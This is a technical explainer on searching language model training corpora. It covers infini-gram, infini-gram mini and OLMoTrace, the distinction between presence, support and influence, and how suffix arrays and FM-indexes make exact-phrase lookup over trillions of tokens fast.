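# Searching training data to trace language model outputs: infini-gram, OLMoTrace and the limits of text matching

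## What can it mean to say that a model's output came from its training text?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a very large body of existing text. Training-data search systems index that text so that users can search it for the same words that appear in a model's output. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle) released the best-known engine, infini-gram, in 2024. A year later, an Ai2 team built OLMoTrace on top of it. OLMoTrace takes a finished response from one of Ai2's OLMo models and shows, within seconds, which stretches occur word for word in the model's training text, and in which documents.

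People use these systems to check a factual claim against a source, to see whether a striking phrase is new, to find private information in a corpus, or to learn whether test questions leaked into the training data (benchmark contamination). In each case, the search finds a string in the training text that matches the query. Saying that an output "came from" a matching document can mean several things, and the match is direct evidence for only one of them.

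### Tokens, stages and scale

Models read and write text in tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer word breaks into several. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. If each word counts as one token, "The space needle was built" contains three 3-grams: "The space needle", "space needle was" and "needle was built". A span is a continuous stretch of tokens in a model's response. It is a verbatim match if it occurs token for token in the training corpus, so "World Fair" does not match "World's Fair", and a difference of one capital letter also breaks a match.

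Developers train current models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a broad collection of text, mostly web pages. In mid-training, developers use a smaller, more specialised mixture. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the OLMo 2 models, credits this mixture with significant gains on many benchmarks. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using example dialogues, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The stages vary between models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the next generation of these models, describes an additional stage after mid-training that extends the length of text the model can handle. The training corpus is all the text used in these stages.

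*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) gives the training data sizes for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a chat model with 32 billion parameters. The mid-training figures exclude sources already used in pretraining.

| Stage | Documents | Tokens | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion | 99.2% |
| Mid-training | 81 million | 34 billion | 0.7% |
| Post-training | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion | 0.03% |
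| Total | 3,164 million | 4,611 billion | 100% |

Someone who read five tokens a second without ever stopping would need about 29,000 years for these 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

A training stage's share of the text is a poor guide to its importance or to where matches turn up. Post-training is the smallest stage, but it is the one that makes the model answer questions. When an OLMo model solved a problem from a mathematics contest, Liu and colleagues found one line of its arithmetic, which calculated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the post-training data. An index of the pretraining text alone would have covered 99% of the corpus and could still have missed that line. Even the full index omits the answers that a model generates itself and learns from during reinforcement learning, because it contains only the stored prompts and reference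 answers for that stage.

### Presence, support and influence

Liu and colleagues give the example of an OLMo response containing the words "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace highlights the words and lists documents that contain them. A user who concludes that the model got the sentence from its training data may mean any of three things.

*Presence* is the claim that a given text occurs in the training corpus. It concerns strings and nothing else. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, write the test for a single document as a function. Let y be the model's output, let i and j mark the beginning and end of the span z within it, and let s be a document. Then

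$$v_{\mathrm{EM}}(z,s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y[i:j] \text{ occurs word for word in } s\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The span is present in the corpus if at least one document scores 1. The calculation doesn't use the model, so two very different models trained on the same corpus get the same result for the same span.

*Support* is the claim that a training document states or entails the model's output. It concerns meaning, so a paraphrase counts. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a test in which human judges decide whether it is right to say "According to this source, ..." followed by the model's statement. A supporting document need not be correct. Piktus, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *The ROOTS Search Tool*, searched the training corpus of the multilingual model BLOOM and found at least five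 snippets containing arguments that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. If BLOOM repeated this falsehood, those snippets would support its output.

*Influence* is the claim that the output would have been different, or less probable, without the document s. It compares the real model, trained on a corpus D, with the model that the same training would have produced from D without s. Worledge and colleagues distinguish two ways to score the difference. The first measures the change in loss, a number that rises as the model gives the original output less probability. The second checks whether the content of the answer changes. Their example is a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If the model trained without s answers "3,475,000 meters", only the wording has changed. If it answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the answer has lost information, so s contributed to it in the second,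 stronger sense.

The Space Needle sentence shows how the three claims can differ. Suppose the corpus holds hundreds of pages about the tower. One is a quiz that prints the sentence exactly as OLMo wrote it, under the heading "True or false?", without an answer. This page demonstrates only presence, because it contains the sentence without asserting it, and the model would very probably have written the same thing without the quiz. Another page, a history of Seattle, says the city built the tower for the Century 21 Exposition, the 1962 world's fair. It supports the output but shares almost no wording with it, and it has no noticeable influence, since removing one of hundreds of such pages would change next to nothing. If every page about the tower worded the fact differently from OLMo, a search for the sentence would find nothing even though the corpus supported it many times over.

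An article on the Eiffel Tower and the Paris world's fair of 1889 may have made the output more probable by helping to teach the model that cities build towers for world's fairs, even though it neither contains the sentence nor states the fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) examined the training passages that their method rated most influential for a model's factual answers. Many stated the fact in question, but others only strengthened the model's expectations about a type of relation, or about common names and entities.

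Piktus and colleagues found the phrase "death of Queen Elizabeth" 231 times in BLOOM's training corpus, always about Elizabeth I, who died in 1603. Nothing in the corpus supported a statement about the death of Elizabeth II in 2022. A model also does not necessarily learn a text that appears in its corpus. BLOOM failed to complete a less famous passage from *Macbeth*, for which they found at least seven sources, but correctly completed Hamlet's "To be or not to be", for which they found at least 47. When they asked BLOOM a nonsense question about the Golden Gate Bridge crossing Egypt, it replied that the bridge had once travelled from San Francisco to Cairo. The corpus did not mention the bridge or anything else making that journey. Training text must have shaped the reply, since it shaped the model, but no phrase search could identify which text.

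The claims also differ in how hard they are to test. With an index, checking presence takes well under a second. Checking support requires a human or machine reader to judge what a document means. Measuring influence directly would require another training run for every document in question, and Chang and colleagues point out that developers can hardly afford the first run. Researchers therefore estimate influence, most often with gradient-based methods, which use how training on a document would change the model's parameters. Because presence is the easiest claim to establish, it is tempting to settle for it, even though the people who run the search usually want to know about support or influence.

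### One word for two claims

The research literature adds to the confusion by using "attribution" for both support and influence. Rashkin and colleagues use it for support, calling a statement attributable if an identified source backs it. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Riedl, 2026) uses it for influence, defining training-data attribution as a measure of how strongly each document affects a model's predictions on a benchmark. Chang and colleagues use the word both ways in one paper. They call the whole field "training data attribution", but distinguish "attribution", finding passages that entail a fact, from "influence", finding passages that change the model's prediction.

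Worledge and colleagues called the term "attribution" overloaded and proposed "corroborative" attribution for support and "contributive" attribution for influence. They classed exact matching as corroborative, the strictest of three tests, ahead of paraphrase and entailment. The quiz page is a reason to keep matching separate from support, since a document can contain a sentence without asserting it. Support does not depend on the model. If a different model produced the same sentence, the same documents would support it, and those documents need not be training data. Influence is specific to one model and its training run. To tell which of the two a paper on attribution studies, it helps to look at what it measures. Judgements of whether a passage entails a statement concern support, and changes in loss or probability concern influence.

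### Searching after the answer

OLMoTrace looks much like a chatbot that cites its sources, but it searches for matching text after the model has answered, not before. In retrieval-augmented generation, the technique behind services such as Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the system first searches a collection for documents relevant to the user's question, then adds them to the model's input before the model writes its answer. The retrieved text can therefore shape the answer directly, and anyone who runs the system can test whether it did by leaving a document out and asking again.

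OLMoTrace searches only after the response is complete, and the documents it displays were not in the model's input. If one of them affected the response, it did so through training, and leaving it out now would mean training the model again. Liu and colleagues therefore warn users not to treat the results as causes of the output, or as supporting evidence or citations for it. They justify the design with the heuristic that training examples which share wording with an output are likely to have influenced it. This is a reasonable guess, but the search cannot test it.

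Other tools also run a search after the model has responded, but they search text other than the training data. Google's Gemini app has a feature that compares parts of a response with current Google Search results. This may help a user decide whether a statement is true, but it reveals little about training because the live web is not the text Gemini was trained on.

### Access to the whole corpus

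A single match shows that a text is in the corpus, but a failed search shows that it is absent only if the index covers the whole corpus, which few outsiders ever get. *OLMo* (2024), the paper that introduced Ai2's models, noted that developers often withheld pretraining data even when they published the model itself. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) observed that the developers of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had disclosed little about the sources, size or contents of their pretraining data. At the end of November 2026, Ai2 wrote that researchers still often had only a model's final weights. The exceptions are "fully open" models, whose training data, code and weights are all public. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement of November 2025 names Stanford's Marin and Swiss AI's Apertus alongside Ai2's own models. Only the company behind a closed model could run OLMoTrace on it, because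 no one else has the data.

Outsiders can't search a closed model's training data, so they search public corpora that probably resemble it. Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026) describes how the research group of Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, used infini-gram to check a prize-winning short story that readers had accused of being machine-written. The story's phrase "sour tang of fermenting" echoed a line on a fan-fiction website. Chakrabarty regards such matches as circumstantial evidence to consider alongside an AI detector's score. That seems right, because a match shows that a phrase exists in public text, but not whether a model wrote the story, which model it was, or whether that model trained on the fan-fiction page.

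### How the tools developed

Infini-gram's data structure, the suffix array, was first used in this field to clean training data. A suffix array is a sorted list of every position in a text. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, used suffix arrays to find and remove repeated passages of 50 tokens or more. One 61-word sentence occurred 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. In 2023 Piktus and colleagues reused the code to offer exact search of BLOOM's 1.6-terabyte corpus, with a second index for looser keyword queries. Later that year Elazar and colleagues made ten corpora searchable with Elasticsearch, a general-purpose search engine that uses a different kind of index. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, returned to suffix arrays and the code of Lee and colleagues, and indexed 5 trillion tokens.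 They built the search engine in order to make a language model that predicts the next token purely by counting n-grams. In 2025 OLMoTrace applied the engine to the output of a model whose entire training corpus was available. Liu (2025), in *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data*, describes infini-gram mini, a version from the same year that needs a twelfth of the storage and that its developers used to index 83 terabytes of text. According to Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026), in *InfiniSearch*, the indexes from the two 2023 projects have either gone offline or require users to host them themselves, and infini-gram's is the only public, searchable index of a corpus on this scale that they know of.

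## How can trillions of tokens be searched for an exact phrase?

The training corpus of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct takes up 9.2 terabytes at two bytes per token. Reading it all from a disk at one gigabyte per second would take more than two and a half hours, and a program that scanned the corpus would need that long for every query. Search engines avoid the scan by building an index beforehand, a separate file arranged so that each query requires reading only a tiny part of it.

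One candidate is a table that lists every phrase in the corpus with its count. Google made such a table in 2006 from a trillion tokens of text, but it covered only frequent phrases of up to five tokens. Longer phrases make the table explode. A document of m tokens contains about m²/2 phrases, since a phrase can start and end anywhere. Liu and colleagues work out the total for the 5 trillion tokens they indexed, which come from about 6 billion documents. With N tokens in all, D documents and N_d tokens in document d, the number of phrases is

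$$\sum_d \tfrac{1}{2}N_d^2 \;\ge\; \frac{N^2}{2D} = \frac{(5\times 10^{12})^2}{2\times 6\times 10^{9}} \approx 2\times 10^{15}.$$

A table of every phrase would have to cover two quadrillion phrases, nearly all of them different, because long phrases rarely repeat. Even a table limited to phrases of at most five tokens would take 28 terabytes for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens.

### Sorting every position in the text

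A suffix array makes it possible to count a phrase of any length without storing a single count. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with the string "aabaca". A suffix is the text from some position to the end, so this string has six suffixes, one for each position from 0 to 5. In alphabetical order they are:

| Rank | Position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | a |
| 1 | 0 | aabaca |
| 2 | 1 | abaca |
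| 3 | 3 | aca |
| 4 | 2 | baca |
| 5 | 4 | ca |

The suffix array is the column of positions: 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4. A program doesn't need to store the suffixes, because it can read each one from the original string by starting at the listed position.

Each occurrence of a phrase is the start of a suffix, and sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. A phrase's occurrences therefore form a single block in the array, however far apart they are in the text. In the example, the letter "a" occurs four times and fills ranks 0 to 3, where the array gives its positions as 5, 0, 1 and 3. A program needs to find only the two ends of a phrase's block to count the phrase and locate every occurrence.

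The program finds the start and end of the block by binary search, the way people look up a name in a printed directory. For "ab", it starts in the middle, at rank 3. The suffix there is "aca", which sorts after "ab", so the block begins at rank 3 or earlier. Rank 1 holds "aabaca", which sorts before "ab", so the block begins after rank 1. Rank 2 holds "abaca", which starts with "ab", so the block begins there. A similar search for the first suffix after the block stops at rank 3. The count is therefore 3 − 2 = 1, and the array entry at rank 2 gives the match's position, 1.

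Each step halves the remaining range, so the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the corpus size. Five trillion tokens need about 43 steps, and doubling the corpus adds one more. For a phrase of length L in a text of length N, Liu and colleagues give the search time as O(L + log N), meaning that it grows no faster than L + log N. Plain binary search has a slightly worse bound, O(L · log N), because it may compare the whole phrase again at every step. To achieve the better bound, a program must track how much text neighbouring suffixes share and skip the part it has already compared. The difference hardly matters here because computers typically fetch data in blocks of 4,096 bytes, enough for about 2,000 tokens, so comparing a long phrase takes barely more time than comparing its first token.

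### How infini-gram stores the index

Jiacheng Liu, infini-gram's lead developer, knew suffix arrays from programming contests, where they have about a million entries. Liu (2025) recalls in *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* that the language-model corpora needed arrays a million times longer. At that length, each byte per entry adds terabytes to the array.

Infini-gram sorts text by token rather than by letter. It first converts the corpus to a sequence of token numbers and stores each number in two bytes, which can hold 65,536 different values. It reserves one of these values to mark the boundary between documents. For each token, the suffix array holds a five-byte pointer to its position in the sequence. The index therefore takes seven bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes for the 4.6 trillion tokens in OLMo-2-32B-Instruct's training data.

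The pointer's length limits how much text one array can cover. Five bytes can distinguish about 1.1 trillion byte positions, and each token occupies two of them, so an array can point to at most 2³⁹ tokens, roughly 550 billion. Memory is also a limit, because sorting jumps around the text so much that the token row has to stay in the machine's working memory while the program builds the array. Infini-gram's guide *Indexing Custom Datasets* recommends filling at most 80% of the memory with the token row. On a machine with one tebibyte (about 1.1 trillion bytes), that allows about 440 billion tokens.

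Larger corpora must be split into pieces called shards, each with its own suffix array. The engine searches all the shards at the same time and adds up their counts, which gives the same answer as a single index. If developers delete documents from a corpus, they can index those documents separately and subtract their counts instead of rebuilding the whole index.

Liu and colleagues indexed RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, in about 48 hours on a single machine with 128 processors. Searching the index requires no graphics processors, and it uses little memory because the index can stay on disk.

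A pointer gives a position in the token row, but users usually want to see the surrounding document. Infini-gram keeps a separate file with the starting position of each document, and another binary search in that file finds the document containing the match. Without this file, the engine would have to read outwards from the match until it reached a boundary marker, and some documents run to 20 million tokens. Other files hold details such as each document's source and web address. Together, these files are tiny compared with the suffix array because a corpus has far fewer documents than tokens.

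### Why disk reads set the speed

When the data is stored on disk, a search spends nearly all its time reading data rather than comparing text. At each step of the binary search, the engine reads an entry of the suffix array and then the text it points to. A lookup with about 40 steps therefore needs about 80 reads, which have to happen one after another because each comparison determines where to read next.

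Liu's solution was to fetch data before the search needs it. The result of the next comparison can't be predicted, but the next three steps can reach only 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 array entries. The engine requests all 14 at once, so the right one is probably in memory by the time the search reaches it. The text is harder to fetch early because the array entry gives its location, so the engine must read the entry first. After some tuning, Liu settled on fetching entries three steps ahead and text one step ahead. According to Liu and colleagues, fetching ahead makes searches about five times faster.

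In their timings, the length of the phrase made little difference. On RedPajama, counting a single token took 9 milliseconds on average, and counting a phrase of either 5 or 1,000 tokens took 19 milliseconds. On the Pile, which is about a quarter of the size, counting a 1,000-token phrase took 14 milliseconds.

The early reads speed up one user's search but leave less disk capacity for other users, since most of the data they fetch goes unused. Liu ran infini-gram on cloud disks that allow 16,000 reads a second. At 80 reads per lookup, such a disk supports at most 200 lookups a second on a single shard, even with no wasted reads. Liu therefore turned off the early reads for the public service that answers automated queries, where total capacity matters more than the speed of any one query. By July 2025, that service had answered more than 700 million queries.

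Searching an index on disk still takes some memory. The operating system keeps an eight-byte record for every 4,096-byte block that a search has touched, and Liu found no way to clear these records. On a 32-terabyte index, they could grow to about 63 gigabytes. Liu's server ran out of memory every few days until the service was moved to a larger machine. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a newer engine that also finds near matches and deliberately keeps a thinned-out copy of the index in memory. The paper reports that the engine needs one disk access per exact lookup and runs about 33 times faster than infini-gram.

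### Continuations and combined queries

The block that holds a phrase also contains everything that follows it in the corpus. Liu and colleagues give the example of "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern", which occurs 42 times in a corpus and is followed each time by "Approach", the last word of a well-known textbook's title. The occurrences of the longer phrase, which includes "Approach", form a smaller block within the block for the shorter phrase. Dividing the longer phrase's count by the shorter phrase's count estimates the probability that "Approach" comes next, here 42/42 = 1.

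The language model that the engine was built for finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the corpus and predicts the next token only from what follows that ending there. Suppose the corpus is "aabaca" and the prompt is "bab". The whole prompt doesn't occur in the corpus, but its ending "ab" does, followed by "a", so the model gives "a" a probability of 1. Computing such a probability on RedPajama took 135 milliseconds, because the engine must first find the longest ending that has a match.

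Infini-gram can also search for phrases that occur near each other. *API Endpoint*, the manual for the public service, says that users can join phrases with AND and OR. OR is applied before AND, the reverse of the usual convention in logic. The query "natural language processing OR artificial intelligence AND deep learning OR machine learning" therefore finds places where "natural language processing" or "artificial intelligence" appears near "deep learning" or "machine learning".

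These combined queries are less reliable than a search for one phrase. By default, the engine counts two phrases as occurring together only if no more than 100 tokens separate them, and users can raise that limit to 1,000. When a phrase has more than 50,000 matches, the engine examines a random sample of 50,000 and estimates the rest. According to the manual, the estimate can be zero even for simple pairs such as "birds AND oil", so a zero is not evidence that a corpus lacks the combination. Counting a single phrase requires no sampling, because the engine calculates the count from the two ends of the block, however long the block is.

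For a single-phrase search, the engine converts the query to tokens and finds only matches that begin and end at token boundaries. A search for "a", for example, counts the word "a", not the letter. The index may also use different tokens from the model under study. According to the manual, the indexes for the OLMo 2 models use the tokens of Llama 2, an older model from Meta.

### An index smaller than the text

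Most pretraining corpora draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that holds about a petabyte of text and grows every month. An index of the whole archive would cover much of the training data even of models whose developers disclose nothing. Liu estimated that just storing a suffix array for it in the cloud would cost $560,000 a month. Christina Boucher, a computer scientist at the University of Florida, told Liu about the FM-index, a compressed index related to the suffix array. Paolo Ferragina and Giovanni Manzini had introduced it in 2000, and biologists use it to search genomes. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the FM-index to web text.

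An FM-index stores a reordered copy of the text that compresses well and a small sample of the suffix array, instead of the original text and the full array. The short string "aabaca" can show how a search works without them.

The **Burrows-Wheeler transform** adds an end marker, "$", which sorts before every letter, to the end of the text. It sorts the suffixes as before and records the character that comes just before each one in the text. The suffix at position 0 has nothing before it, so it gets the end marker.

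| Row | Position | Suffix | Character before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | $ | a |
| 1 | 5 | a$ | c |
| 2 | 0 | aabaca$ | $ |
| 3 | 1 | abaca$ | a |
| 4 | 3 | aca$ | b |
| 5 | 2 | baca$ | a |
| 6 | 4 | ca$ | a |

The last column, read from top to bottom, is "ac$abaa". This is the Burrows-Wheeler transform of the string. It has the same characters as the string in a different order. In longer texts, the transform tends to group equal characters together. For example, suffixes that begin with "he " are next to each other in the sorted list, and the character before them is very often a "t".

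**The last-to-first mapping.** Row 4 holds the suffix "aca$", and the character before it is "b". Putting the two together gives "baca$", which is the suffix in row 5. The same step is possible from every row, and a program can make it without seeing the suffixes. It relies on a regularity in the table: the first "a" in the last column belongs to the first row that starts with "a", the second "a" to the second such row, and so on. This holds because rows that start with "a" are in order of whatever follows that "a", and the last column lists its "a"s in the same order. For a row i whose last column contains the character c, the mapping is

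$$\mathrm{LF}(i) = C[c] + \mathrm{rank}(c, i).$$

C[c] is the number of characters in the text that sort before c, and rank(c, i) is the number of times c occurs in the last column above row i. In the example, C is 0 for "$", 1 for "a", 5 for "b" and 6 for "c". The "b" in row 4 has no other "b" above it, so the mapping gives 5 + 0 = 5, which is correct.

Each application of the mapping moves one position to the left in the original text. Starting from row 0, the mapping visits rows 1, 6, 4, 5, 3 and 2. The last-column entries in these seven rows are "a", "c", "a", "b", "a", "a" and the end marker. In reverse order, the letters spell "aabaca", so the transform contains the complete text and the original can be discarded.

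**Backward search.** To find a phrase, the program starts with its last character and works towards the front. It keeps a range of rows, from lo up to but not including hi, that begin with the part of the phrase it has processed. For each new character c, it replaces the range with

$$lo' = C[c] + \mathrm{rank}(c, lo), \qquad hi' = C[c] + \mathrm{rank}(c, hi).$$

For "ab", the range begins as all seven rows, so lo = 0 and hi = 7. The program takes "b" first. The last column has no "b" above row 0 and one "b" in total, so the new range runs from 5 + 0 = 5 to 5 + 1 = 6. It holds only row 5, the one suffix that starts with "b". The program then takes "a". The last column has two "a"s above row 5 and three above row 6, so the range becomes 1 + 2 = 3 to 1 + 3 = 4. Only row 3 remains, so "ab" occurs once. The search took two rounds because the phrase has two characters, and the number of rounds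 doesn't depend on the length of the text.

The search ends at a row, which must then be converted to a position in the text. A full suffix array would give the position directly, but it would take up the space that the FM-index is meant to save. A **sampled suffix array** keeps only some of the entries. Suppose it keeps every third one, for rows 0, 3 and 6, with positions 6, 1 and 4. The search for "ab" ends at row 3, which has a stored entry, so the program reads off position 1. The search for "ac" ends at row 4, which has no stored entry. The program then applies the last-to-first mapping, which moves one place left in the text each time. The first step leads to row 5, which has no entry either, and the second leads to row 3, which has position 1. Since the program moved two places left, "ac" is at position 1 + 2 = 3.

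The search is fast only if rank can be computed without scanning the last column each time. Infini-gram mini stores the column as a wavelet tree, a hierarchy of rows of bits that divide the characters into smaller and smaller groups. For "ac$abaa", the top row can mark each "a" with a 1 and everything else with a 0, which gives 1001011. The number of "a"s above row 5 is then the number of 1s in the first five bits, which is two. Lower rows separate the remaining characters. Frequent characters are separated out near the top and so use fewer bits, which accounts for much of the compression.

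To display a passage, the program has to find the row for a position in the text. It gets a starting point from a sample of the inverse array, which lists the row for each position. It then recovers the characters one by one, from the end of the passage back to its beginning.

### Infini-gram mini in numbers

Xu and colleagues keep every 32nd entry of the suffix array and every 64th of its inverse. The index is 0.44 times the size of the text, yet anyone who has it can reconstruct the text. Storing fewer entries would shrink the index towards 0.26 times the size of the text, which is the size of the compressed transform alone, but each lookup would need more steps to reach a stored entry.

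The best existing FM-index software did most of its work on a single processor. Xu and colleagues divided the work among many, which cut the time to index an 8.7-gigabyte file from 5,847 seconds to 324. Indexing their first 46 terabytes (the Pile, a filtered web corpus called DCLM-baseline and three monthly crawls from early 2025) took 50 node-days, or 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors. Four more crawls brought the totals to 83 terabytes and 99 node-days. Because each shard can be indexed independently, 137 such machines could have finished the whole job in 19 hours. The team estimates that indexing all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 node-days. The index would take up about 440 terabytes.

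Repeated text makes the index slower to build, because two suffixes take longer to compare when they start with more of the same text. Over 60% of the documents in the Pile are duplicates, and sorting a 653-gigabyte shard of it took 11.6 hours, compared with 8.2 hours for a slightly larger shard of DCLM-baseline.

The savings in space come at the expense of speed. Backward search needs further disk reads for every character of the query, so long queries take longer. Xu and colleagues timed both engines on the Pile:

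| Length of query | Infini-gram | Infini-gram mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bytes | 13 ms | 106 ms |
| 20 bytes | 14 ms | 182 ms |
| 100 bytes | 13 ms | 696 ms |

On DCLM-baseline, which has 25 shards, infini-gram mini took 0.4 seconds to count a 10-byte string, 2.9 seconds for 100 bytes and 25 seconds for 1,000 bytes, about the length of a long paragraph. Displaying text is also slow, because infini-gram mini reads each character from a different place on the disk. A passage of 3,000 characters took 4.5 seconds. Infini-gram stores the text in one piece and returns it within milliseconds.

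Infini-gram mini also doesn't support AND queries, which check whether two phrases occur close together. It would have to work out the position of every match, taking up to 32 steps for each. A phrase with 50,000 matches could take 1.6 million steps before any comparison began.

Infini-gram mini indexes the bytes of the text rather than tokens, so a query can begin or end in the middle of a word. Matching is still case-sensitive, according to its *API Endpoint*. Xu and colleagues used it to look for benchmark questions in web crawls, a task where the breadth of the index matters more than speed.

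Infini-gram mini also runs on modest hardware. Loading all the indexes takes about 30 megabytes of memory. The University of Graz's *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world* describes an infini-gram mini index of 1.36 billion news articles from 2016 to 2026. The public version runs on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, with an external hard drive. The first query after a period of inactivity takes a few seconds, and later ones take milliseconds.

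### Choosing an index

Other designs balance space and speed differently. A suffix automaton is a network of states joined by links, each labelled with a token. A search follows one link for each token in the query, so the lookup time doesn't depend on the size of the corpus. William Merrill, Noah Smith and Yanai Elazar used a suffix automaton in 2024 to index 1.3 terabytes of text, but Xu and colleagues put its size at 29 times that of the text.

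Elasticsearch, which Elazar's group used for 35 terabytes of text, needs about twice as much space as the text itself. For each word, it lists the documents and positions where the word occurs, much like the index at the back of a book. This suits searches for keywords in any order. To find an exact phrase, it must compare the lists for the individual words, and the lists for common words are very long.

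| Design | Index size relative to text | Main strength | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix automaton | 29 times | Lookup time independent of corpus size | Storage |
| Suffix array over bytes | 6 times | Fast search for strings of any length | Storage |
| Infini-gram (suffix array over tokens) | About 2 times | Fast search and AND queries | Matches only at token boundaries |
| Elasticsearch | About 2 times | Flexible keyword search | Slow for phrases of common words |
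| Infini-gram mini (FM-index) | 0.44 times | Storage | Slow for long queries, no AND queries |

Infini-gram's index is about 2 times the size of the text, but Xu and colleagues give a figure of 6 and describe their own index, infini-gram mini, as 7% of the size of a standard suffix array. An array with a five-byte pointer for every byte of text, plus the text itself, would take 6 times the space of the text. Infini-gram has one pointer per token, and a token in DCLM-baseline averages nearly four bytes of text. At 7 bytes per token, its index of that corpus takes about 30 terabytes for 16.7 terabytes of text, or 1.8 times as much. For the Pile the ratio is 2.1. Infini-gram mini's indexes of the same two corpora take 7.5 and 0.6 terabytes. They are therefore four to five times smaller than infini-gram's, which is a large saving but well short of the roughly fourteenfold reduction that the comparison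 with a byte-level array suggests.

An index can be smaller still if it supports fewer kinds of query. Liu and colleagues mention Data Portraits, a 2023 system by Marc Marone and Benjamin Van Durme that uses a Bloom filter, a compact table of fingerprints. It can check whether a 50-character string probably occurs in a corpus, with a small chance of a false positive, but it cannot count the occurrences or show where they are. That is enough to screen a list of test questions, but not to show a reader the source of a sentence. OLMoTrace has to retrieve documents for hundreds of lookups per response while the user waits, so for that purpose infini-gram's speed justifies the extra storage.

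## How does OLMoTrace find the training documents that match a response?

Infini-gram can find any phrase in a corpus, but the user has to know which phrase to look for. OLMoTrace picks the phrases automatically. In the Ai2 Playground, a public chat site, a user asks an OLMo model a question and clicks "Show OLMoTrace" below the answer. The site then highlights the matching words in colour and lists the training documents that contain them in a panel beside the answer. Each entry shows an 80-token excerpt around the match, which the user can expand to 500 tokens.

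A response of several hundred tokens almost never appears in full in the training corpus, unless the model is reproducing a famous text. Short pieces of it appear very often, but most are of no interest. Liu and colleagues describe how OLMoTrace handles this in five steps: it finds the longest matching spans, keeps the rarest, fetches documents that contain them, merges overlaps and ranks the documents by relevance.

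An invented example makes the steps easier to follow. A user asks, "Does the Skerry Point lighthouse still help boats?" The model replies: "The old lighthouse at Skerry Point still guides fishing boats home. It is one of the most popular sights on the coast." If each word and each full stop counts as one token, the reply has 24 tokens. Suppose the whole training corpus consists of 16 short documents:

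| Document | Text |
|---|---|
| Travel diary | We walked home past the old lighthouse at Skerry Point. |
| Property listing | Cottage with parking near the old lighthouse at Skerry Point. |
| Newspaper | The lamp at Skerry Point still guides fishing boats into harbour. |
| Hotel brochure | The hotel is close to the best sights on the coast. |
| Twelve recipe pages | It is one of the most popular dishes in the region. |

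### Step 1: find the longest matches

OLMoTrace looks for spans that meet three conditions:

- **Existence.** The span occurs in the training corpus token for token.
- **Self-containment.** The span does not begin or end inside a word, and it contains a full stop or line break only as its last token.
- **Maximality.** The span is not part of a longer span that meets the other two conditions.

The condition on words and sentences is for the reader, because highlights that break it "look weird", as Liu puts it. The maximality condition prevents redundant highlights. If "old lighthouse at Skerry Point" matches, "old lighthouse" must match too, so highlighting it separately would add nothing.

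Testing every span would be far too slow. A response of L tokens has about L²/2 spans, so a 450-token response has roughly 100,000. Each lookup takes about 80 disk reads in each of the 12 shards of OLMoTrace's index, and Liu puts the total at 97 million reads. At 80,000 reads a second, that would take 20 minutes.

For an earlier project measuring how much of a text is new, Liu used a shortcut. If a span does not occur in the corpus, any longer span containing it can't occur either, so most spans need no lookup. This left about two lookups per token, or 900 for a typical response. But the program had to make them one after another, and at 20 milliseconds each they took 18 seconds, which was fast enough for research but too slow for a chat window.

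OLMoTrace finds the longest match starting at each token in the response with a single lookup per token, and it can run all the lookups at the same time. Each lookup is a binary search through a sorted list of the corpus's suffixes for the text from that token to the end of the response. The corpus rarely contains all of that text word for word, but the search still ends at the point in the list where the text would belong. One of the two suffixes next to that point always begins with the longest match.

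In the example, the lookup that starts at "at" ends between these two suffixes:

| Source | Text in sorted order | Tokens shared with the response |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus (diary or listing) | at Skerry Point. | 3 |
| Response | at Skerry Point still guides fishing boats home. It is ... | |
| Corpus (newspaper) | at Skerry Point still guides fishing boats into harbour. | 7 |

The longest match from "at" is therefore the seven tokens "at Skerry Point still guides fishing boats".

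No suffix further away can do better, because suffixes with the same beginning form a single block. Suppose a suffix somewhere higher in the list shares its first m tokens with the response text. Everything between that suffix and the response text must then start with the same m tokens, and this includes the response text's immediate neighbour. The neighbour's match is at least as long. The same argument works for suffixes lower in the list. Let q be the response from the chosen token onwards, let p and n be the corpus suffixes just before and just after it, and let lcp be the number of tokens that two texts share at the start. The length of the longest match is

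$$\ell=\max\bigl(\mathrm{lcp}(q,p),\ \mathrm{lcp}(q,n)\bigr).$$

When the index is split into several shards, OLMoTrace searches each one and keeps the longest match. It then looks up that span to find all its occurrences. This second lookup adds few disk reads because it runs right after the first, when most of the data it needs is still in memory.

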